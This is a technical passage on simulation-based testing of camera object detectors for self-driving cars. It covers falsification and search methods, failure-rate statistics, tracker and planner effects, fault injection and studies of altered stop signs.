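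Four detectors were tested on 100 photographs, 60 from dashcams and 40 from COCO, with seven effects applied. Faster R-CNN averaged 71.9% across the effects, YOLO11s 43.5%, YOLOv5s 43.0% and a model from the Detectron2 toolkit 39.6%. The two YOLO models scored almost the same, although they are several versions apart.

| Effect | YOLOv5s | YOLO11s |
|---|---|---|
| Darkness | 88.5% | 90.5% |
| Fog | 59.0% | 61.1% |
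| Sun flare | 50.4% | 52.7% |
| Rain | 39.4% | 40.3% |
| Brightness | 24.0% | 25.0% |
| Shadow | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| Snow | 19.3% | 15.1% |

Faster R-CNN's lead is largest for brightness, where its output did not change on any photograph even at full strength, so it scored 100%. Some of its advantage may come from Pettersen and Zhu's scoring method, which compares only the object that the detector recognises best. If a detector gives two cars in a photograph confidence scores of 0.91 and 0.90, a slight change in brightness could reverse their order, and the method would count a failure although the detector still finds both cars. The method could also miss a real failure if the detector loses a distant pedestrian in light fog while its box around a nearby car stays the same.

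The method also compares the detector's output with its own output on the clear photograph instead of with the ground truth. A detector that labels a van as a bus in the clear photograph and in every foggy version gets a perfect coefficient. In a simulator, a team can avoid both problems by following one pedestrian and scoring each image against her true box.

A safety limit should come from the few per cent of scenes that fail earliest, because many photographs fail well before the average. If a detector fails at an average strength of 60%, with a standard deviation of 25 points, and the results follow a bell curve, about one photograph in six fails at a strength below 35%. The Detectron2 model's standard deviation in fog was 25.1 points. Pettersen and Zhu suggest using the average as the limit instead, which would class Faster R-CNN as dangerous above 70% fog strength. As they point out,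 the limit also needs physical units.

With steps of 2.5%, the search may need 40 images for each photograph and effect. Binary search would need about six. It tests the middle of the range, then repeats on the lower half if the detector fails and on the upper half if it does not. But it works only if failure is monotonic, meaning that a detector that fails at one strength also fails at every higher one.

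Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian at fog strengths between 30% and 40%, detects her again above that range, and misses her at every strength from 80% up. Binary search first tests 50%, where the detector succeeds, so it then tests only higher strengths. It converges on 80% and never tests the range between 30% and 40%.

Pettersen and Zhu leave open whether detectors are monotonic, but their results give reason to doubt it. The confidence of all four detectors dropped sharply with the slightest snow, then rose again as the snow got heavier. Pettersen and Zhu blame the software that draws the snow, because all the detectors reacted the same way. Small steps are safer until somebody has tested the particular detector and effect.

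### Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI

Increasing one effect at a time cannot reveal failures that occur only when effects combine. In falsification, the team specifies a requirement and the scenes it cares about, and an algorithm searches for a scene in which the system violates the requirement.

Scenic is a programming language for describing such scenes. A program for the wet-road example could place a pedestrian anywhere within 6 metres of the car's path, set the visibility between 50 and 500 metres, and park a car so that it hides at most half of the pedestrian. Each run produces a different scene that fits this description. As *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI* (2021) explains, the program defines a probability distribution over scenes, so a team can make some scenes more likely than others. Newer versions of Scenic also describe behaviour over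 time.

VerifAI runs the search. It takes a scene from the Scenic program, sends it to the simulator, and scores how well the system met the requirement. It then stores any failures in a table and chooses the next scene. A passive sampler, such as random sampling, makes this choice without using earlier results, while an active sampler uses the scores to move towards scenes where the system is more likely to fail.

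For this to work, the score must measure how close the system came to failing. In the wet-road example, it could be the car's distance from the pedestrian when the planner first receives the detection, minus the 53 metres the car needs to stop. Scenes that score +20, +6 and +1 metres all pass, but the last nearly fails, so the search should try similar scenes next. If the score were only "pass" or "fail", the search would have nothing to guide it until it found a failure by chance.

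One of VerifAI's active samplers uses the cross-entropy method. It draws a batch of scenes, keeps those with the worst scores, and adjusts the distribution so that similar scenes become more likely in the next batch. If the worst tenth of the scenes mostly have a visibility below 100 metres, the next batch will contain more scenes with fog that thick.

*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated crash caused by a detector. A car had to change lanes around a broken-down vehicle behind traffic cones. It estimated its distance from the cones with a network based on squeezeDet, a small one-stage detector, and started to change lanes when the estimate reached 15 metres. The search could vary the position and direction of every object, the colour of the broken-down vehicle, and the car's speed and reaction time. It found that the network failed to detect the cones when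 the vehicle behind them was orange, so the car changed lanes too late and hit the vehicle.

Few engineers would have included an orange vehicle in a test grid. Once they know about the failure, they can easily guess the cause and check it by rendering the same scene with the vehicle in other colours. VerifAI's table of failures helps them find the cause because it lists the settings of every failed scene, so they can look for recurring values.

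Researchers still use Scenic. *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) uses a language model to turn descriptions of real crashes into Scenic programs, then runs them on Autoware in CARLA with varied positions, speeds and weather. Starting from real crashes keeps the search near situations that are known to occur.

### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary or genetic algorithm represents each scene as a list of numbers and makes a group of scenes more dangerous over many generations. Ebadi, Moghadam and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection*, used one to test Baidu's Apollo with a pedestrian crossing the road.

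1. Write each scene as a list of numbers from −1 to 1, one for each setting, such as the pedestrian's path and speed, the time of day and the weather. If the time can range from 7:00 to 17:00, a value of 0.5 stands for 14:30.
2. Create a group of random scenes, for example 10.
3. Run each scene and compute its score. The score is the car's distance from other road users, summed over the run, minus the length of the car's journey, minus 1,000 for each collision. A lower score is more dangerous.
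4. Pick a few scenes at random, keep the one with the lowest score, and repeat until there is a new group.
5. Change each scene in the new group slightly, with a probability of 95%.
6. Return to step 3 until the budget runs out.

Many genetic algorithms also use crossover, which combines settings from two scenes. Ebadi and colleagues left it out because it could disturb the order of the settings. Limited to 200 runs of about 10 seconds each, or 33 minutes in total, their search caused twice as many collisions as random testing, and the failing scenes were more varied.

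The simulator gave Apollo the true positions of all objects, so these runs did not test a detector, despite the paper's title. Fog or dark clothing could not hide anyone from Apollo, and the collisions came from the later parts of the software. To test a detector with the same algorithm, a team would have to run the detector on rendered images and replace the score in step 3 with one for detection, such as the distance margin in the wet-road example.

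Many other guided searches look for crashes. In *CORTEX-AVD*, Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues (2025) combine Scenic and CARLA with a genetic algorithm that scores simulations out of 22, with 10 points for a collision and up to 12 for close distances and short times to collision. They ran 18,000 random simulations and 18,000 guided ones in about 135 hours, or 13.5 seconds each. The guided simulations produced more high-risk events, but the score does not measure whether a detector missed anything.

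*Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Pham, Yang and Yang, 2024) presents SimsV, a tool that searches for scenes in which Apollo's perception goes wrong and then checks the effect on the whole system. Fuzzing means repeatedly changing a program's input to make it fail. SimsV found weaknesses that led to collisions in the simulator.

Guiding a search takes extra computation. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) reports a median success rate of 70.0% for a guided search on robot navigation and 53.85% for an unguided one, but the guided search took 5,915 seconds and the unguided one took 3,752. If both tried the same number of tests, the unguided search had more successes per hour. The extra computation would matter much less in a simulator where each run is slow.

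*SimFusion* (2026) shortens the running time by using two simulators, one fast and simple, the other slow and detailed. Its evolutionary search starts from a Latin hypercube sample. A trained classifier estimates whether the two simulators would agree on a scene. The fast one runs the scene if agreement is expected, and the slow one runs it otherwise. For a camera detector, the classifier would have to be very good at recognising scenes where the simpler graphics change what the detector finds.

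### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation does more work to choose each scene, which is worthwhile when runs take a lot of time or computation. It fits a statistical model, often a Gaussian process, to the results so far. For any untested scene, the model predicts a score and an uncertainty, which is small near earlier runs and large far from them.

The algorithm then looks for scenes that have a bad predicted score or a large uncertainty. One common rule subtracts twice the standard deviation from the prediction and picks the lowest result. Suppose the score is again the distance margin for the pedestrian, and there are two candidates:

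- **Moderate fog at noon**, near several earlier runs. The predicted margin is 4 metres with a standard deviation of 1, which gives 4 − 2 × 1 = 2.
- **Light rain with a low sun**, unlike anything so far. The predicted margin is 9 metres with a standard deviation of 5, which gives 9 − 2 × 5 = −1.

The algorithm runs the low-sun scene because a failure is more plausible there, even though the predicted result is better. It then adds the actual result to the model and repeats the process. VerifAI also offers this method, and *D4+* (2025) uses it with the cross-entropy method to find dangerous manoeuvres in CARLA.

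*Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) describes a good way to check such a search. The researchers first ran a full grid over three settings for a motion planner to find where the car would leave the road, then tested whether Bayesian optimisation could find the same regions with far fewer runs. They warn that the search can get stuck in a local minimum, where every small change makes the scene safer although worse scenes exist elsewhere.

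A team testing a YOLO detector could check its search method against a full grid of simulations over three settings, such as visibility, the height of the sun and how much of the pedestrian is hidden. If the search misses a failure region that the grid contains, the method is not ready for eight or ten settings, where a full grid would be too large to run as a check.

### Impossible scenes and repeated failures

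A search for low scores will exploit any weakness in the setup, including flaws in the simulator. If the easiest way to make a detector miss a pedestrian is to place her inside a parked van, such scenes will soon fill the results. The team has to exclude these scenes, for example by requiring at least a third of the pedestrian's body to be visible.

Combining scenes through crossover can also join features that do not fit together, as *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* notes. Shimanuki and colleagues assign a score of −1 to scenes that cannot run and exclude them from the next generation.

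A search may find the same failure many times. *DreamTest* (2026) trains a model to imitate a simulator and uses it to pick promising tests, which it then confirms in the real simulator. On DonkeyCar, a small self-driving car, a genetic search with this model found 36.8 failures per run on average. Of these, 33.0 were exact repeats, because the search had settled in one dangerous area, and 3.8 were new. Simply ranking candidate tests by the same model's predictions of danger found 12.2 new failures.

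Dreossi and colleagues distinguish passive samplers, which suit a team that wants varied failures, from active samplers, which are efficient at producing many similar ones. A practical compromise is to run an active sampler several times from different random scenes, group the failures by their scene settings, and count the groups.

### Why guided search gives no failure rate

Suppose a detector fails in 20 of 10,000 equally likely scenes, a rate of 0.2%. If a guided search runs 500 of those scenes and finds 15 of the failures, the detector has failed in 3% of the runs, which is 15 times the true rate. A less effective search of 500 scenes might find only two failures, or 0.4%, with the same detector. The failure rate in a search depends on how effective the search is, so a team cannot use it to compare two detectors unless the searches were equally effective on both.

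Dreossi and colleagues tested a controller that balances a pole, and it failed in 38 of 1,000 runs. That 3.8% is an estimate of the failure rate over the ranges they chose only if the runs were sampled randomly. The figure caption describes random sampling, but according to the text of the paper, a reward function guided the choice of runs.

The failure rate on a grid also depends on which conditions the grid includes. In the first NIST set, three quarters of the scenarios have an obstructed sign and two thirds have fog, so even an exact count of the failures would not give the share of real stop signs that the detectors would recognise too late.

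A team can correct for uneven sampling if it knows the probability of each kind of scene, both in the test and on the road. Suppose thick fog makes up half of 1,000 random runs but only 1% of driving. The detector fails in 50 of the 500 foggy runs and in 1 of the 500 others. The raw rate is 5.1%, but the rate on the road would be

0.01 × 10% + 0.99 × 0.2% ≈ 0.3%

This correction, a simple form of importance sampling, works for random runs with known probabilities. A genetic algorithm builds each scene from earlier ones that scored badly, so the probability of generating a given scene is usually unknown and the correction can't be applied.

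### How much a clean random test proves

To estimate a failure rate, a team draws independent random scenes from a fixed distribution and counts the failures. Often there are none, which does not mean the rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

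Under the rule of three, a team that sees no failures in 3,000 runs can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A single failure in those runs raises the limit to about 1 in 630.

The runs must be independent. If 3,000 images come from one simulated drive past one pedestrian, they are closer to a single run. The team must also fix the detector and the pass rule beforehand. If it changes the threshold after a failure and keeps counting, the earlier runs will have tested a different system from the later ones.

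The limit of 1 in 1,000 applies only to the distribution of scenes the team sampled. If thick fog makes up 1% of the 3,000 runs, only about 30 runs are foggy, and the rule of three gives a limit of only about 1 in 10 for the failure rate in fog. To reach 1 in 1,000 for fog alone, the team needs 3,000 foggy runs. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a study of a lidar detector, likewise evaluates performance separately for each condition and leaves the vehicle manufacturer to supply the frequency of each condition on the road.

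Even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may be far too high. If each car in a fleet of 1,000 meets one pedestrian a day in the tested situation, the fleet would average one failure a day. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a team would need 3 million runs without a failure, which would take one computer 347 days at 10 seconds per run.

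## Following a detection error through to the vehicle's behaviour

Simulated tests produce a list of scenes in which the detector missed someone. Many of those misses would never affect braking, because the tracker, the lidar or the planner makes up for them. Others could lead to a collision even though the detector found the person in most frames. The team has to follow each error through the rest of the driving stack to tell the harmless misses from the dangerous ones.

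### Three detections to start a track, five misses to end it

Two settings determine how a tracker handles an unsteady detector: how many detections it needs to start a track, and how many misses it needs to delete one. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, give these settings for several systems. Autoware.AI, an early version of Autoware, starts a track after three consecutive detections and deletes it after five consecutive misses. Apollo uses four detections and six misses, and one research tracker waits for 40 misses before deleting a track.

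Suppose a tracker with the Autoware.AI settings processes 10 frames per second in a car travelling at 50 km/h. The car moves 1.39 metres between frames.

| Step | Time | Distance the car travels |
|---|---|---|
| First detection to third detection, when the track starts | 0.2 s | 2.8 m |
| Last detection to fifth miss, when the track ends | 0.5 s | 6.9 m |
| End of the track to the earliest possible new one | 0.3 s | 4.2 m |

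Starting a track takes little time if the detections are steady. If the detector first finds a pedestrian at 60 metres, the planner receives the track when the pedestrian is about 57 metres away, which is still more than the 53 metres the car needs to stop on a wet road.

Once the tracker is following a pedestrian, a gap in detections of up to four frames is usually harmless, because the tracker keeps moving her along at her last estimated speed and the planner still receives a position. If she was walking at 1.5 metres per second and stopped just after the last detection, that position is wrong by 0.6 metres after four frames.

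A fifth miss has a much larger effect. The tracker deletes the pedestrian's track, and even if the detector finds her again in the next frame, the planner's input doesn't include her for 0.3 seconds. A car that had begun to brake may release the brakes during that time. The tracker also has to estimate her speed from scratch.

Flicker does the most damage before the tracker has started a track. Suppose the detector repeatedly finds a pedestrian for two frames and misses her in the third, throughout the approach. Its recall for her is 67%, but the tracker never gets the three consecutive detections it needs to start a track, so the planner never receives a track for her. If the same pattern begins after she has a track, it has almost no effect, because one detection in every five frames, a recall of only 20%, would be enough to maintain it.

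Real flicker is less regular, and the detector will usually find the pedestrian in three consecutive frames eventually as she gets larger in the image. A tracker that accepted any three detections in five frames would start her track by the fourth frame, but it would also start more tracks from false alarms.

The result also depends on the frame rate. At 30 frames per second, five misses last only 0.17 seconds, in which the car moves 2.3 metres. If a team runs its simulator at a different frame rate from the car's camera and doesn't adjust the tracker's settings, the tracker it tests will have a longer or shorter memory than the one in the car.

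### What the planner does without a label

If the camera detector misses a pedestrian but the lidar registers her, the car may brake late because the planner has no predicted path for her.

Suppose she is walking towards the car's path at 1.5 metres per second and is 2 metres from it when the car is 45 metres away. A planner that predicts her crossing can start to brake at once, but one that treats her as a stationary obstacle beside the road does not brake until she reaches the path 1.3 seconds later. By then the car is 26.5 metres away. At 50 km/h it needs 27 metres to stop on a dry road with a one-second reaction time, so it would hit her at low speed.

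Many missed detections don't change what the car does. If the car is already stopping for a red light, missing a pedestrian on the crossing beyond it does not affect the braking. The same is true of missing someone who is walking away from the road. Testers can check this in a simulator by running the scene twice, once with the detector's boxes and once with the true ones, and comparing where the car stops.

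### The Tempe crash

The 2018 Tempe crash shows that an object can reach the tracker early without affecting the vehicle's plan. Uber's system first detected the woman with the bicycle 5.6 seconds before impact, but each time it changed her class, it lost the earlier positions it needed to estimate her speed.

The NTSB's timeline can be used to estimate the effect of the lost history. At 44 mph, a car with a one-second reaction time and a friction coefficient of 0.75 needs about 46 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 2.3 seconds at constant speed. The software therefore had about 3.3 seconds after the first detection to determine that she was crossing. At a normal walking pace she would have covered more than 4 metres in that time, far enough for a tracker with an intact history to estimate her speed.

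The system did not predict that she would be directly in the car's way until 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 24 metres from her. Full braking at that moment, with no delay, would have reduced the impact speed to about 14 mph.

The software was one of several causes of the crash. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors.

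A team can test for this weakness without camera images by giving the tracker correct boxes for a crossing pedestrian, changing the label every half second, and checking whether the predicted path still crosses the road. Recall would not reveal the problem, because it does not measure whether the tracker has kept its estimate of the object's speed.

### Open-loop and closed-loop results compared

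Tracing errors in this way would be unnecessary if open-loop scores already showed which scenes end badly. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) examined whether the scores do this for three networks that steer a car from camera images. They call open-loop tests "offline" and closed-loop tests "online".

The tests used 90 scenarios generated in PreScan, a commercial driving simulator, with different roads, weather and traffic. In the open-loop test, a network passed a scenario if its average steering error was less than 2.5 degrees. In the closed-loop test, it passed if the car stayed within about a metre of the centre of its lane.

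| Network | Passed both tests | Failed both | Failed only in closed loop | Failed only in open loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 36 | 40 | 1 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 15 | 57 | 0 |
| Komanda | 13 | 23 | 53 | 1 |

The open-loop and closed-loop tests disagree in 46% of the scenarios for Autumn, 63% for Chauffeur and 60% for Komanda. In all but two of the 152 disagreements, the network passed the open-loop test, but the car then left the safe part of its lane in the closed-loop test. Both exceptions were close to the limits, and the car would probably also have failed the closed-loop test on a longer road.

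The difference arises because small errors add up. In one scenario, the steering error stayed below 1 degree in every frame, but the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane. A car pointing 1 degree away from its lane at 30 km/h drifts that far in about 10 seconds. The open-loop test cannot show this drift because its images come from a car that follows the road correctly whatever the network does.

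Ul Haq and colleagues also looked for rules to identify scenarios in which the open-loop test, which takes fewer resources, was enough. No rule predicted agreement between the two tests with an accuracy above 71%, so they concluded that testers could not safely use open-loop results to reduce the number of closed-loop runs.

These results apply only partly to object detectors. All three networks drove poorly, failing at least 72 of the 90 closed-loop scenarios. Steering errors also move the car, which makes the next image harder for the network. A missed pedestrian usually leaves the car on course and is easier to detect in the next frame, so the timing of a detector's errors matters more than their total.

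The CARLA study by Schreier and colleagues found a much closer relationship between a detector's average precision and the car's collisions. The two findings are compatible because average precision over many scenes can rank detectors well even if an open-loop score for one scene is a poor predictor of whether the car will crash in it.

### Adding errors to the detector's output

Closed-loop tests with rendered images are slow, and a good detector rarely makes the errors that a team wants to study. Engineers can use output-level fault injection to create those errors directly, without running a detector. The simulator supplies a list of the objects' true positions, and a program deletes, moves, delays or adds objects before the list reaches the planner.

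*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026) uses this method at a simulated intersection without traffic lights. A "hallucination" here is any false perception, including a failure to perceive something. A car has to cross a one-way street on which five other cars have the right of way. Its controller predicts when the intersection will be free and adjusts the car's speed to arrive in a gap.

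The experiments covered six kinds of error in 200 combinations of type, setting, probability and duration, with about 50 runs per combination. The final data include 9,661 runs with fault injection switched on and 8,695 without it. Both sets have ordinary sensor noise, so the baseline does not represent perfect perception. About 1% of baseline runs ended in a collision.

| Error | What the controller receives | Collision odds, relative to baseline |
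|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | One of the cars is absent | 5.2 |
| Blind region | Every car in a sector 40 to 60 degrees wide is absent | 4.9 |
| Angular drift | All cars are rotated around the ego vehicle by 5 to 25 degrees | 2.5 |
| Phantom | A car that does not exist | 2.2 |
| Latency | Positions that are about 0.3 or 0.6 seconds old | 1.8 |
| Linear drift | Wrong distances to the intersection | 1.5 (not statistically significant) |

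Removing cars was more dangerous than adding them, which supports the view that a miss is usually the more critical error. The effects of delays and rotations depended heavily on the length of the delay and the direction of the rotation. A 0.6-second delay tripled the odds of a collision, while a 0.3-second delay did not measurably change them. A 25-degree rotation to the right raised the odds to 7.2 times the baseline, but the same rotation to the left had no clear effect.

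It also mattered which car the fault affected. With missed and phantom cars combined, faults involving the first car in the row raised the odds of a collision to 6.1 times the baseline, while faults involving the third lowered them to about a quarter of the baseline. A missed or phantom car can make the controller choose a different gap, which may happen to be safer. A crash count from one traffic pattern therefore cannot show that an error is harmless in general.

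Intermittent faults, which the software switched on or off at random about 69 times a second, raised the odds to 2.3 times the baseline, while permanent faults raised them to 3.9 times. This fits the tracker example, in which a run of consecutive misses does more harm than the same number of scattered ones. However, the altered list apparently went to the controller without a tracker to bridge short gaps, so the intermittent faults may have done more harm here than they would in a full driving stack.

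The study also reports how close the car came to other vehicles, but those figures do not add up. A permanent fault began only if a single random draw at the start of the run activated it, with a probability of 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%. On average, only about 18% of those runs contained a fault at all. Yet the smallest gap to another vehicle, averaged over all of them, was 1.73 metres below the baseline of 8.62 metres. Even if the gap had been zero in every run with a fault, the average could have fallen by only

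0.18 × 8.62 ≈ 1.6 metres

Something other than the injected faults must therefore have differed between the two sets of runs. The collision results are more believable, because the odds of a collision stayed no higher than the baseline at fault probabilities of 1% and 5%, then climbed steadily to 8.5 times the baseline at 50%. Nascimento and colleagues recommend that future studies report how often the faults were actually active.

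Because the method leaves out the detector, the researchers could run the simulations on a laptop, without realistic images, and set the rate and duration of each error exactly. A team can also use the method before it has chosen a detector. If a stack crashes whenever a pedestrian goes undetected for half a second, it needs a better tracker or a longer memory, whichever detector the team buys.

The disadvantage is that random errors don't depend on what is in the scene. A real detector loses people who are distant, badly lit or partly hidden, and it tends to lose them for many frames at a time. Randomly deleting a nearby car in clear daylight may simulate an error that almost never happens. The resulting crash rate measures how sensitive the stack is to an error, but the team still needs detector tests to find out how common that error is.

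### A silent sensor and a noisy one

Faults can also enter one step earlier, in the sensor data. Matos (2025), in *Simulating the effects of sensor failures on autonomous vehicles*, injected such faults between CARLA and Autoware in 50 runs. Each fault either silenced a sensor or added severe noise to its data, starting at one of five points on an urban route. All 25 control runs, which had only normal noise, ended without incident.

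In all five runs where the lidar stopped sending data, the car kept driving until it hit a vehicle or a pedestrian. In all five runs where the lidar was very noisy, the car hit nothing but stopped before finishing the route. Faults in satellite positioning had no effect on the outcome. Severe noise in the gyroscope, which measures how fast the car is turning, caused three collisions, one departure from the lane and one stop.

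A silent lidar leaves the list of objects empty, while a noisy one may fill it with obstacles that do not exist. This probably explains part of the contrast between the two cases, but the car also used the lidar to work out its own position, which may also have contributed.

The runs provide no evidence about camera detectors, because Matos left the camera out when traffic-light recognition did not work in his version of Autoware. The runs do show that lidar can make up for a missed camera detection only while the lidar works. Five runs on one route are too few to estimate a failure rate, even when all five have the same result.

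### Altered stop signs

Researchers have designed printed patterns that make detectors miss a stop sign. Studies usually report the share of images in which the detector misses the altered sign. These signs are therefore a good test of whether a high miss rate leads to dangerous driving.

Wang and colleagues chose five pairings of an altered sign with a detector, covering YOLOv2, YOLOv3, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. They printed the signs at full size, filmed them from 45 metres away down to 4, and measured how often each detector found the sign in each of nine distance ranges. They then drove a simulated car towards a stop sign in the SVL simulator and deleted the sign from the list of detections as often as the detector had missed it in each range. The car used a tracker, a planner from Apollo and a speed controller from openpilot.

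This approach injects faults at the output level, using error rates from a real camera, which avoids one weakness of purely invented faults. However, public detectors stand in for whatever a commercial car uses.

On single images, YOLOv2 missed its altered stop sign in 71.2% of cases, averaged over the nine distance ranges, and YOLOv5 missed its own in 41.0%. But at 25 to 35 mph, none of the five altered signs made the car cross the stop line in any setting where it had stopped correctly for a plain sign.

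Much of the alteration's apparent success comes from distances beyond 20 metres, where YOLOv2 never found the plain sign either. By the same average, YOLOv2 missed the plain sign in 66.4% of cases, so the alteration raised the miss rate by less than 5 percentage points. Between 10 and 20 metres, it found the altered sign slightly more often than the plain one.

The other reason is the position of the misses. The table shows how often YOLOv5 detected each of three versions of the sign. Wang and colleagues designed the last version themselves, with the car's braking distance in mind.

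| Distance | Plain sign | Existing altered sign | Redesigned sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35–40 m | 25.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 30–35 m | 52.3% | 3.9% | 0% |
| 25–30 m | 89.4% | 48.4% | 0.3% |
| 20–25 m | 98.7% | 88.2% | 6.6% |
| 15–20 m | 100% | 99.7% | 52.8% |
| 10–15 m | 100% | 100% | 95.7% |

A car braking at 6 m/s² needs about 20 metres to stop from 35 mph. YOLOv5 detects the existing altered sign in 88.2% of frames just before the car reaches that distance, which is enough to start a track, so the car stops. It detects the redesigned sign in only 6.6% of those frames, and the car crossed the line in all ten runs.

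From 30 mph, the car needs about 15 metres, and it crossed the line in eight of ten runs with the redesigned sign. From 25 mph, it needs about 10 metres. YOLOv5 finds the sign in nearly every frame before then, and the car crossed the line in none of the runs. (A further change to the design raised this to one run in ten.)

The same detector failure can be harmless at 25 mph but cause a violation every time at 35 mph. A miss rate averaged over all distances does not show this difference.

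Braking strength also matters. At 35 mph with braking limited to 3.4 m/s², violations occurred with the existing altered sign in 20% of runs using Apollo's tracker settings and 50% using Autoware.AI's. Stopping at that rate takes about 36 metres, a distance at which YOLOv5 detects even the plain sign in only a quarter of frames, so some of these violations might have happened with a plain sign too.

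The simulation probably makes the stack look more robust than it is, because it deletes each detection at random and independently. Suppose a detector misses the sign in 9.6% of frames, as YOLOv3 did with one altered sign at 15 to 20 metres. If the misses are independent, the chance that any given five frames in a row are all misses is

0.096⁵ ≈ 0.000008

Real misses cluster, so five in a row would be much more common than if misses were independent. Also, zero violations in only ten runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true violation rate of up to 26%.

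The results were less reassuring for pedestrians than for existing signs. Wang and colleagues repeated the test with a T-shirt whose printed pattern makes detectors miss the person wearing it. Even with the existing design, the car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs on average. With YOLOv5, it did so in none of the ten runs at 25 mph, one at 30 mph and six at 35 mph. The published comparison has no runs with an ordinary shirt, so it is unclear how many of the collisions the pattern caused.

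### Where along the approach detection fails

In *WIP*, a 2024 work-in-progress paper, Li, Dai and Xiong looked at the same question with newer detectors. They placed plain and altered stop signs, pedestrians and parked vehicles at three locations in CARLA. A car approached each from 50 metres away at 30 mph, and the smallest versions of YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 processed the recorded video.

On still images of the altered objects, YOLOv5's average confidence was 0.08 and YOLOv8's was 0.63. On the video, both detectors did much better. Between 25 and 5 metres from the stop sign, average confidence was about 0.8 in most cases and differed little between plain and altered signs.

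A human driver needs about 36 metres to react and stop from 30 mph. By that distance, YOLOv5 had not detected the stop sign or the pedestrian, and YOLOv8 had detected the sign and the vehicle but not the pedestrian. Detection also dropped sharply in the last 5 metres, but by then the car should already have been braking.

Li and colleagues compare these results with a minimum braking distance of 15 metres for an automated car, taken from the stop-sign study. That distance doesn't include reaction time. Adding the 0.8 to 0.9 seconds that NIST cites for automated cars raises it to about 26 or 27 metres, so a detector that becomes reliable only at 25 metres would be slightly late.

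The detectors also performed differently by location, even though the weather and the speed were the same. They did best on the stop sign at the second location and on the pedestrian at the third. A team that tests only one street may therefore mistake the effect of a background for the effect of an altered sign. Because the detectors processed recorded video, their errors could not change the car's speed, so the study cannot show whether any error would have caused a violation.

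### Signs in commercial cars

Commercial systems add another step between the detector and the driver. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the security conference NDSS, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested altered signs from academic studies against the sign recognition in production cars. Some signs worked every time against one function of one system, but the results did not carry over to other systems, and the overall success rate was much lower than the academic studies had suggested.

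A likely reason is that many commercial systems keep a recognised sign in memory until the car has passed its position. Hiding the sign from such a system means hiding it in practically every frame. If the detector misses a sign in 90% of frames and the misses are independent, the chance that it finds the sign at least once in 30 frames is 96%. This memory could also make a false alarm worse, because the system may keep using one wrong reading for some distance.

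Neither the academic tests nor the commercial ones show that altered signs are harmless or dangerous in general. In the stop-sign scenes of NIST's CARLA tests, for instance, an altered sign lowered the detectors' confidence well inside the stopping distance, but the tests had no tracker or sign memory, which might have compensated for this.

### Slowing down without stopping

A vehicle can also respond to a hazard too weakly. In May 2026, Waymo recalled its driving software because vehicles slowed for floodwater but might not stop. The slowing suggests that some part of the system had detected the water, but does not show whether the fault lay in the depth estimate or in the planner's choice of speed.

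This differs from the Zoox recall two months later, in which the software might not detect heavy smoke at all. A test of hazard detection alone could have passed the Waymo vehicles and failed the Zoox ones, although both could drive into danger.

Even a detector with a class for standing water would not measure the water's depth. A closed-loop test therefore needs a requirement for the vehicle's behaviour, such as stopping before any water too deep to cross. The simulator has to vary the water's depth as well as its appearance, because a shallow puddle and a flooded underpass can look much the same on camera.

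## Using the results for retraining, monitoring and the safety case

Once a team has found that missing a pedestrian caused a late stop, it can retrain the detector on similar scenes, add a monitor that warns of such misses on the road, or use the result as evidence in a safety case. It cannot use the same images for all three, because once the detector has been retrained on a scene, success in that scene no longer shows how it would handle a new one.

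### Retraining on counterexamples

In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (2018), Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues describe a way to turn failures into training data. A counterexample is an image that the detector gets wrong. The method works in a loop:

1. A sampler picks the settings of a scene, such as the background, the positions of the cars and the brightness, and an image generator produces the picture with its correct boxes.
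2. The detector processes the picture.
3. If the output is wrong, the software stores the picture and its settings in an error table.
4. The team looks for settings that recur in the table and generates more pictures with them.
5. The team adds the counterexamples to the training set, retrains the detector and starts again.

Ordinary augmentation crops, mirrors or brightens training images at random, so many of the new images show things the detector already handles. Adding counterexamples, which are images the detector gets wrong, focuses the training on its weaknesses. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues compared the two approaches on a car detector and reported better results with counterexamples.

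The fourth step needs care when most of the failures are nearly identical. Suppose a search finds 300 images in which the detector misses a pedestrian whose legs are hidden behind the same grey car. A detector retrained on these images may learn to report a person above every grey car. To prevent this, the team can also render each scene without the pedestrian, so that the training set includes grey cars with nobody behind them, and vary the car and the street.

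The team also has to hold back some failures for testing, and it should hold back whole drives rather than individual images. If the 300 images come from ten simulated drives and the team picks 60 at random for testing, most test images will have a nearly identical neighbour in the training set. Holding back two complete drives avoids this.

### Weather training on a racetrack

More synthetic training does not always help. Pettersen and Zhu compared four versions of a YOLOv5s detector that finds the coloured cones along a racetrack for Oxford Brookes University's driverless racing team. They tested the versions on 100 real track images using their first-failure coefficient, the average strength at which an artificial effect changes the output.

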